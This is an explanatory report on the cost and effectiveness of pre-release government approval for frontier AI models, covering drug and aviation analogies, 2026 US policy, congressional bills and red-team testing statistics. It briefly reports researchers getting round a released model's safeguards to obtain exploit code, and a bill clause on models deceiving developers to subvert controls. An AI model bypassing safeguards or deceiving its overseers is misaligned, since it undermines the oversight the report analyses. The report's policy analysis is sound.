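# Reducing the Cost and Delay of Pre-Release Approval for Frontier AI While Keeping Oversight Effective

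## What pre-release approval of AI models is, and how it works today

Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release an AI model until a public authority has reviewed the results of safety tests and agreed to the release. Governments have long required such approval for new medicines and new types of aircraft. The proposals for AI concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Few companies can afford to train them, and advocates of approval fear that such models could help people build biological weapons or could escape human control. The United States has reviewed some frontier models before release since the summer of 2026, under a formally voluntary arrangement. Three proposals in Congress would write into law a power to block dangerous models.

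Pre-release review costs money and delays products. Some of that cost and delay comes from tests that find real dangers. The rest, which adds no safety, is called regulatory overhead, and a regulator who tries to cut it can easily cut useful tests too. How much can be cut depends on what a developer has to show, at what stage, and to whom.

### Testing joined to a veto

American drug approval grew out of a mass poisoning, which *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes at the start of its proposal for AI. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required firms to give the Food and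 Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) find two linked powers at the core of the FDA's work. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as putting a product on sale, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step, in whole or in part. Carpenter and Ezell call this combination approval regulation. An approval gate is the point at which the firm must stop and wait for the regulator's decision. A regulator can place a gate at release, but also before training begins or before a company's own staff start using a finished model.

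Several related policies do not include a veto over release. A disclosure rule requires the developer to hand over information but lets it decide whether to release the model. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results but gave officials no say over release based on those results. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's work. The developer may lose customers or face lawsuits after a bad finding, but it can still release the model if nobody holds a veto. In voluntary testing, even the test is optional. For example, a developer can choose whether to give model access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

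The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, enforced by penalties, but has no general requirement that a regulator approve a model before release. It does require high-risk uses of AI to be assessed beforehand for conformity with standards. Carpenter and Ezell treat this assessment as a control on market entry that is distinct from approval regulation.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that each of the two powers makes the other work. Firms follow the regulator's rules on how to test because they need the results to win approval. They also test more than they would by choice, since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would want before a launch. Drug companies earn most from their newest medicines, partly because of patents, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator improves its chances of getting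 them and can shorten the wait.

Carpenter and Ezell also observe that most of the expense of approval comes from the experiments done before the agency's decision, rather than the decision itself. If that holds for AI, faster decisions by the regulator would save developers little. Larger savings would have to come from requiring fewer tests, sharing tests between models, or running them when they don't delay release.

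Drug approval also depends on conditions that regulators can't create by decree. A molecule is well defined, so it is clear what the FDA has approved. Few enough firms develop new drugs that regulators can keep track of them. Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for estimating how often it will. Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians. Insurers help enforce the rules because they generally pay only for products on their lists.

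Carpenter and Ezell find several of these circumstances weak or missing in frontier AI. The regulated product is hard to define. The possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probabilities reliably, and a harm may spread beyond where it began. Many separate parties help build and deploy a system. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think a direct copy of the FDA would suit AI poorly, though they expect that experience with other AI rules and better test methods could solve some of these problems.

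Salvador is more hopeful, mostly for other reasons. Reaching dangerous capabilities takes large investments, so the regulator would have few models to review. Developers also build these models in a fairly standard sequence of steps, and the regulator can put approval gates between those steps. But Salvador too counts reliable safety tests among the unsolved problems, so the two works are closer on measurement than their tone suggests.

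### One complete design

*Certified Safe* is useful because it follows a model through the whole approval process. Salvador based that process mainly on type certification, the procedure the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs.

The approval process begins while the developer is still planning the model. If the planned training run would use more than a set number of calculations, known as the compute threshold, the developer must apply for a Training Authorization. The application describes the model, gives a timetable for training and estimates how the model's capabilities will grow during it. The regulator also verifies that the developer has put the agreed safety and security measures in place. Training may begin only once the regulator consents, so the developer needs approval months before there is a model to release.

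While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator writes a Certification Basis, a list of separate requirements for legal deployment, and the developer writes a certification plan with a set of experiments for each requirement. A hypothetical requirement might be that the model must not give a novice substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. The plan would then describe a trial in which novices attempt the relevant steps with and without the model. Salvador also recommends that regulators consider estimating capabilities at checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training, to learn how predictable its progress is.

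The experiments take place after training. The regulator verifies them and checks the results against each item on the list. If the model satisfies every requirement, the developer receives a model deployment card, which sets out the conditions under which it may legally deploy the model. A model could therefore be approved for one kind of release and still be illegal to offer in another. The card comes with instructions for continued safety, which set out the protective and security measures that the developer must maintain after approval.

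Salvador places one gate before release, in addition to the one at release, because a trained model can do harm without being released. Someone could steal a copy, or the company could quietly use the model internally. A regulator who steps in only at release has no control over either.

Salvador supports the aviation pattern by citing its safety record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Design certification is only partly responsible for this impressive record, since pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed. The count also excludes the 346 people who died abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

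Salvador names five main difficulties in carrying out the scheme:

- Developers may deploy a model without permission, for instance internally.
- The regulator needs a list of requirements that is specific and testable and yet leaves no important danger out.
- Somebody has to devise experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement.
- A compute threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models, so that harmless ones end up in the process.
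- The regulator has to keep overhead low enough to preserve American innovation in AI.

Filtering and overhead are two of the five. In 2024 Salvador placed research on both among the less urgent recommendations, but said agencies and firms must have done it by the time approval regulation comes into use. Something close to approval regulation came into use in the United States in 2026.

### American practice since June 2026

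According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing of powerful models in 2023. The federal government later grew more worried that overregulation would discourage AI development, and it opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump nevertheless signed Executive Order 14409, which created a government review of frontier models before release. Participation is formally voluntary. The review may last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft of the order. Officials select models for review using a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests whose details they keep secret. Because the tests are secret, a developer cannot be sure whether a new model will be selected, whereas it can work out in advance whether a training run will cross a compute threshold.

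The order left the working details to a later framework, which the administration had not published by mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether a developer in the scheme may still share its model with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*). The last question matters to any country that wants to run its own tests.

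The critics' main charge is that a voluntary review has become a licence in practice, which Conner calls de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made the same case after OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few trusted partners at the government's request and then received the go-ahead for a broad launch in July. On this view, it makes little difference that OpenAI agreed to wait, because it still asked officials and launched widely once they said yes.

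The charge is largely right by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because models are tested before release and the government's answer determines what happens next. But the review is voluntary, so a developer that refused it would not be breaking the order. Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug companies suggests why a request can still work nearly as well as a command. A frontier developer expects to submit another model within months, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the people who will examine it.

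The scheme is much less open than the FDA's. A drug company can read the rules by which the agency will judge its application, but the test that selects frontier models for review is secret, and the framework was still unpublished four months after the order. This probably adds overhead, because a company cannot easily plan a launch around a review whose scope it has to guess. It also makes the review hard to evaluate, because outsiders who don't know what officials test for cannot tell whether 30 days is generous or far too short.

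The SI Force, a White House body, has since also required frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the government uses the auditors' findings in deciding on release, the auditors will in effect carry out part of an approval review. If only the companies receive the findings, the audit will be a separate process that cannot block a release and adds to the cost of the review.

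### The gates in three congressional proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on the pre-release approval step itself and on who does the testing. Two would assign testing to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies authorised to assess developers or models against public rules.

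| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | What can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | No release without prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and a power of the Commerce Secretary to block release |
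| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill from Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | A government power to block, without binding federal safety standards |

Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, comes closest to the classic form. It would create a full licensing regime, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. This would burden developers but also give them more clarity than the unpublished framework did in October, because a statute has to specify publicly who needs approval and from whom.

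The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, which addresses Salvador's worry that companies could use unapproved models themselves. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the inputs to development, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a power would apply even if no release were planned, so it would regulate development as well as sales.

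The bill's sponsors describe it in milder terms. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cited civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Her Republican co-sponsor Celeste Maloy said that companies should show they had "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Maloy's remark implies that developers bear the burden of proof, as they do under drug law, whereas an emergency power requires officials to find the danger before they can act.

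The difference would matter at once, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government would hold a veto without most of the testing regime meant to inform it. Officials would have to rely on whatever developers chose to tell them or the existing voluntary review found.

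Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, basing it on a much longer discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes that first version, in which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the verification organisations. The Under Secretary would also receive reports of critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' own safety frameworks. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

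Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. Because it has no binding standards, it would probably be a light burden for most models. But developers would have no fixed federal list like Salvador's Certification Basis to prepare against, and officials who wanted to block a model would have to argue the case afresh each time.

MONITOR and FRONTIER also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If release requires approval, a short-staffed regulator that fails to respond keeps the model off the market, and the delay hurts the developer. If the government can only block a release, the developer can release the model when the regulator fails to respond, and the public bears the risk that nobody examined it closely.

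## What regulatory overhead consists of and how large it is

A review puts five kinds of burden on a developer and on the people around it:

- The developer runs tests that it would otherwise have skipped.
- Its staff write reports, answer officials' questions and travel to meetings.
- A finished model waits while the regulator works.
- The developer does not know what result will satisfy the regulator, so it may prepare for the wrong questions or put off its plans.
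- Other people pay too. Customers go without the model, and a small company may decide that it cannot afford to enter the market.

Any of these can improve safety. An extra test may expose a danger, and a report may give officials someone to call when something goes wrong. Even uncertainty can help, because a developer that does not know the exact test cannot train its model to pass it. Separating overhead from useful oversight therefore requires looking at what each step achieves, which is hardest when the same step both delays a model and improves it.

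### A two-week delay that finds a flaw

Suppose a regulator delays the release of a finished model for two weeks. On the third day, the regulator's testers discover that a simple trick gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer fixes the fault by the seventh day, and the testers confirm the fix on the eighth. The file then sits on an official's desk until the fourteenth. The review as a whole was well worth having because the first eight days made the model safer, but the last six days were overhead.

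The answer changes if the developer's own testers would have found the same trick before launch, because the eight days then added little more than a second opinion. A review that finds nothing can still be worthwhile. If one model in ten has a serious flaw and nobody can tell in advance which one, all ten need review. So it is fairer to judge a step by what it could be expected to catch before anyone saw the result. A step is overhead if the regulator could drop it, or do it faster, without approving a larger number of dangerous models.

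Salvador assigns research on cutting overhead to both agencies and firms, and both stand to gain. Developers launch sooner, and regulators, who have few people able to test a frontier model, lose less testing time to pointless forms. Their interests conflict when they have to decide which steps are pointless, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to call any test that delays its launch overhead.

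Carpenter and Ezell locate most of the cost of drug approval in the tests before the decision, because a company has already paid for its evidence by the time the regulator decides. The company tests a molecule on animals and then in a series of human trials, adds data on manufacturing, and submits everything in a large dossier. Only the testing that it would not have done by choice counts as a cost of the review. If an AI developer would have tested its model for 25 days anyway, but tests for 35 because the regulator asks, the burden is ten days. Whether those ten days are overhead depends on what problems the extra testing could have caught.

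### The price of a day's delay

A review usually delays a model's release by less than the review's full length, because it overlaps with the developer's own testing. If a 30-day review begins on the same day as the developer's final 25 days of tests, it adds five days, because the developer could not have launched before day 25 anyway. More generally, if the developer's tests last T days and the review starts s days after they begin and lasts R days, the added delay is s + R − T days, or zero if that is negative. A 30-day review that could start only after the developer had finished would add the full 30 days, even if the same officials ran the same tests.

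The losses from each day of delay are also limited because customers keep using and paying for the old model while the new one awaits approval. The developer loses only the extra income the new model would have brought in, and customers lose what it would have done better or more cheaply.

According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year in July 2026, or about $178 million a day. If a new model raised that by a tenth, a figure chosen for illustration, each day of waiting would cost nearly $18 million in sales. The five days in the example would cost about $89 million, and 30 days would cost about $534 million. Counting all of the company's revenue as lost would make these estimates ten times as large.

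The $89 million overstates lost profit, since serving the extra customers would have cost money. Some of the lost sales would also go to rivals, which hurts the developer much more than it hurts the economy. But customers often gain more from a better model than they pay for it, and the figure leaves out that extra gain. If the customers include people who defend computer networks, a delay can also reduce safety.

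### GPT-5.6, June and July 2026

In June 2026 the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company for such a limit ahead of a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, he called the limit "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

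CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

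OpenAI had planned to launch openly on 26 June, so all 13 days count as added delay for the general public. For many customers the daily loss was probably modest. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes Terra, the middle of the model's three versions, as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. Customers waiting for Terra could keep using GPT-5.5, so they lost 13 days of savings. Customers who needed Sol, the strongest version, lost more, because spending more on GPT-5.5 would not reliably have replaced it. OpenAI said that cyber defenders were among those who lost out and that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

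How much of the delay was overhead depends on the results of the testing. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*), but he did not describe them. If the changes fixed a serious flaw, the episode resembles the useful part of the two-week review above, but if they were cosmetic, most of the 13 days was overhead.

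Unclear rules account for some of the delay either way. OpenAI pointed out at the time that companies and the government were working without finished standards for such releases. Altman told CNBC, as cited by Smillie, that government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he guessed that the next model would go through much more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. If he is right, both sides spent part of those 13 days working out the procedure, and a written one could have saved that time without removing any tests.

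### The withdrawal of Claude Fable, June 2026

The Fable episode began after the model's release, although the US government had already helped test it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked for thousands of hours in total with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack Claude Fable 5's safeguards. It released the model on 9 June and, on the same day, gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

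At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order.

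Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

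According to Asianet Newsable, David Sacks, a former US government adviser on AI, blamed Anthropic. He wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, and said he was bewildered by the company's unwillingness to comply with safety requests it had previously called its highest priority. If he is right, Anthropic could have avoided the outage, or at least shortened it, by agreeing sooner. This is difficult to settle from outside because the detailed technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the flaw was minor. Anthropic did report, however, that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

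Very little of the cost came from pre-release review, which was over by the time the order arrived. Most of it arose because nobody had settled in advance how serious a jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards) must be before the government steps in. Every model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks. Anthropic conceded that developers had no agreed way to rate their severity and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes pre-approval in general, complained that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It thought the informal process was in some ways worse than a formal licence, which at least comes with reasons and a chance to appeal.

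The choice of legal tool added to the regulatory overhead. A rule about nationality cut off American users, who were not its target. It also created work for Anthropic's customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

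Withdrawing a model is also more disruptive than delaying it, because customers who have moved their work to it have to move back. Some may then look for a supplier whose service no foreign government can cut off. Fortune (2026) raised this possibility while Fable was still offline, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, concluded that countries should diversify.

The new filter is a continuing burden on programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. If the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models, programmers are putting up with these false alarms for very little extra safety.

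Investors also had to allow for another ban. The forecasting firm FutureSearch modelled Anthropic's value 90 days ahead, both during the ban and after it. Its central estimate stayed at about $1.1 trillion. Its pessimistic estimate was $627 billion during the ban and rose to about $720 billion after it ended, which the firm estimated undid half to three-quarters of the damage. The dollar figures come from one forecaster's model and deserve little weight, but part of the damage plausibly outlasts the ban. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October prospectus for selling shares to the public that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business.

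### What testing and compliance cost

Paperwork is the most visible part of the burden, but for a large developer it is probably the smallest. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a report before they release or modify a frontier model. According to Brookings, the report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act overlaps with SB 53 but differs in detail. Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The shorter deadline may have some value, but reporting one incident under both laws duplicates some of the work without improving safety.

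New York has since brought its rules closer to California's, with changes that take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She objected to the uncertainty as much as to the amount of work.

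Estimates of the hours needed for compliance are poor. The official estimate for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for AI developers was 333 hours in the first year. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, asked three chatbots to estimate the same work. Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. These estimates are weak evidence for AEI's conclusion that official figures are systematically too low, because they differ by a factor of four and one is below the official figure. Even 1,140 hours would cost $228,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, which is a small amount for a frontier developer.

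European figures vary far more, mainly because they describe different things. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the EU's AI Act, collects some of the highest figures, including up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance and as much as 17% on top of development costs. The 17% figure makes sense for a modest product, since €400,000 is 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million project but roughly a thousandth of the cost of a frontier training run. For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. That estimate rests on a draft of the Act, and The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules.

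Developers can lower their compliance costs in Europe by signing the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Regulators assume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

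Running standard tests is cheap compared with building a model, but it is getting more expensive. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that, at April 2025 prices, testing GPT-4.5 cost about $81 on a set of hard science questions, $197 on a set of hacking tasks, and $1,265 on a set of long assignments for AI assistants. By November 2026, *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into a computer-checkable form, had cost $125,606 for nine models, or about $14,000 each. More than half of that money went on tasks that at most one of the nine could solve. This matters for safety testing because reviewers also want to know what a model can do at the edge of its abilities, where it works longest and fails most often.

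Attacking a model's safeguards takes more computing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours for automated attacks on GPT-5.6. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, this comes to about $1 million to $2 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses that price range for a newer and faster chip, so the true cost was probably lower. OpenAI would presumably have run most of these attacks without a government request, in which case most of this expense is not a cost of review.

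Outside audits are harder to price because there is less experience with them. Brundage (2026) says in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Nobody has yet established how much data and computing an auditor needs to do the job properly, a question that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) addresses.

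These sums can be compared with the cost of a large training run. The most expensive single run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. A reasonable round figure for a large run is therefore $500 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Share of a $500 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| One model's run through *AutoformBench* | about $14,000 | 0.003% |
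| Automated attacks on GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | $1 million to $2 million | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Five days' delay in the example above | $89 million in sales | 18% |

Even this comparison overstates the burden. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Spending has grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, the automated attacks on GPT-5.6 would equal less than half an hour of Anthropic's spending.

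Besides costing money, safety tests occupy chips that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments. But there is a good deal of research computing to draw on. At one frontier lab, at least 73% of spending on computing in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

For a leading developer, then, waiting is likely to cost far more than paperwork or computing. This is consistent with Carpenter and Ezell's point about drugs, because tests can still be the main cost of approval for AI, though mostly through the delay they cause. A $2 million test that runs alongside the developer's own work costs much less overall than a $20,000 test that delays the launch by a week.

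These costs are proportionally larger for a small company, because many of them are about the same size for every developer. A cost of $1 million, for example, would have been 0.02% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but 0.7% of the $141 million that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent over a comparable year. Lawmakers in California and New York have responded by reserving the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York had previously based its threshold on computing power. The revenue threshold protects new entrants more reliably, but a company can train a dangerous model before its annual revenue reaches $500 million.

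## Effective oversight and the trade-off with speed

A quick, cheap review may be efficient, or it may simply let everything through. To tell which, a regulator needs a definition of effective oversight that does not depend on cost. Oversight is effective if it passes four tests:

- It detects dangerous models.
- The regulator can verify what developers tell it.
- The regulator can refuse a release, and developers believe that it would.
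- The prospect of review changes how developers build and test models before they submit them.

### How well a review meets these tests

A test that finds no failures can be very weak evidence of safety, because the chance of detecting a failure depends on how often it occurs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance. The test therefore catches common failures reliably but often misses rare ones, which may include the catastrophic failures that an approval gate is meant to stop.

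Verification can fail in several ways. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator may never learn that a laboratory exists, or may know about the laboratory but see only some of its tests. It may also review a model but never see a modified version that someone releases later. A veto gives developers a reason to hand over evidence, but that reason weakens once they have approval. Drug companies promised 85 follow-up studies for medicines approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of those promises five years later, according to a count that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Verification also requires staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and far fewer people oversee AI developers.

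The power to refuse approval matters because without it, a regulator that finds a danger can only warn about it. Voluntary review relies on developers' goodwill, which was enough to make OpenAI wait in June 2026 but might not be enough for a developer with more at stake.

The effect on developers' behaviour is the hardest to observe. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) covers 16,723 drugs with reliable records that got past the preclinical stage in the United States. Companies eventually submitted only 2,789 (17%) to the FDA. They dropped drugs for many reasons, presumably sometimes because they expected a refusal. So the number of refusals is a poor measure of a regulator's effect. If an AI regulator never refuses a model, it may be approving models without proper scrutiny, or developers may be fixing or shelving their worst models beforehand. Outsiders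 can tell the difference only if they learn what developers changed before they applied.

### False clearance and false alarm

A review can err by clearing a dangerous model (a false clearance) or by holding up a safe one (a false alarm). In work on drug approval, these are usually called Type I and Type II errors. Making a safe model wait a month for permission is a false alarm even if the model is then approved.

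Approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one can both kill people. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that patients' use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Critics have also long blamed the FDA for delaying beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, and one estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting, who recount both cases, find the beta-blocker claim plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication.

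Harm from approving a dangerous drug is typically easier to document than harm from delay, because doctors can trace deaths to a drug that patients took, but nobody can name the patients whom a missing drug would have saved. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critical account of the agency, argues that wrongful delay is therefore more dangerous than wrongful approval, because it does not correct itself. A regulator is blamed for approving a harmful drug such as Vioxx but hardly ever for approving a drug two years late, so it will tend to be too cautious. The argument also applies to AI to some extent, but much less where a release cannot be reversed.

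### How long should a review last?

Reforms that shorten a review fall into two groups. Some give the same detection for less cost, for example by removing the days when a file sits on a desk. Others only accept less detection, for example by cancelling half the tests. The two kinds can look identical on a calendar, and a simple formula helps to separate them:

expected loss = (chance the model is dangerous) × (harm) × (share of dangers missed after t days) + (cost per day) × t

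Longer testing reduces the expected harm from clearing unsafe models, but it also delays release. Most of the loss from delay comes from false alarms, because most models that wait are safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and that a dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm. Without review, the expected harm is $400 million. Suppose also that the share of dangers missed after t days is e^(−t/10), so that each day of testing catches roughly a tenth of those still undetected. Testers would then miss 37% of dangers after ten days and 14% after twenty. Each day of delay costs $10 million, which is of the same order as the previous section's estimate for a large developer.

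The first day of testing removes nearly $40 million of expected harm and costs $10 million, so it is worth doing. Each later day removes less. The review should stop when one more day would remove only $10 million, which happens when $100 million of expected harm is left. That is a quarter of the original amount, and e^(−t/10) falls to a quarter after about 14 days.

| Case (invented numbers) | Best length | Dangers missed | Expected harm left | Cost of delay | Total loss |
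|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 days | 100% | $400 million | none | $400 million |
| Basic example | 14 days | 25% | $100 million | $139 million | $239 million |
| Tests twice as fast | 10 days | 12.5% | $50 million | $104 million | $154 million |
| Each day of delay costs half as much | 21 days | 12.5% | $50 million | $104 million | $154 million |
| Harm ten times as large | 37 days | 2.5% | $100 million | $369 million | $469 million |

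Suppose a government orders the regulator to halve the 14-day review to seven days. If the tests stay the same, the share of dangers missed doubles from a quarter to half. The order saves $69 million of delay but adds $100 million of expected harm, so the country is worse off. If the tests have become twice as fast, a seven-day review still misses only a quarter of dangers, and the country saves $69 million with no added harm. The regulator would then do even better to spend some of that saving on three more days of review, which would halve the share missed.

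In the fourth case in the table, the regulator's tests overlap with the developer's own, so each day of review causes less delay. The best review length rises to 21 days, but the total loss falls by a third. A long review is therefore not necessarily a sign of overhead, and a regulator judged only on how many days it takes will pass up this kind of improvement.

Testing can be faster without more computers. Kaur shows that a test's value depends on how much its results differ between dangerous and safe models. For example, if an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against a dangerous one. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to provide as much evidence, if a dangerous model failed once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. But an attack that succeeds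 against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones is nearly useless. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, so they show what a good test could achieve, not what testers achieve now.

By the same reasoning, the regulator can check a reform by running the old and new procedures on a model known to have a dangerous ability and counting how often each one finds it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, a regulator that shortens its review has no good way of knowing whether the new procedure finds dangerous abilities as often as the old one did.

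### What the theory of approval adds

In practice, the developer pays for most of the tests and decides when to submit. The formula leaves this out, but economists have studied how it changes the result.

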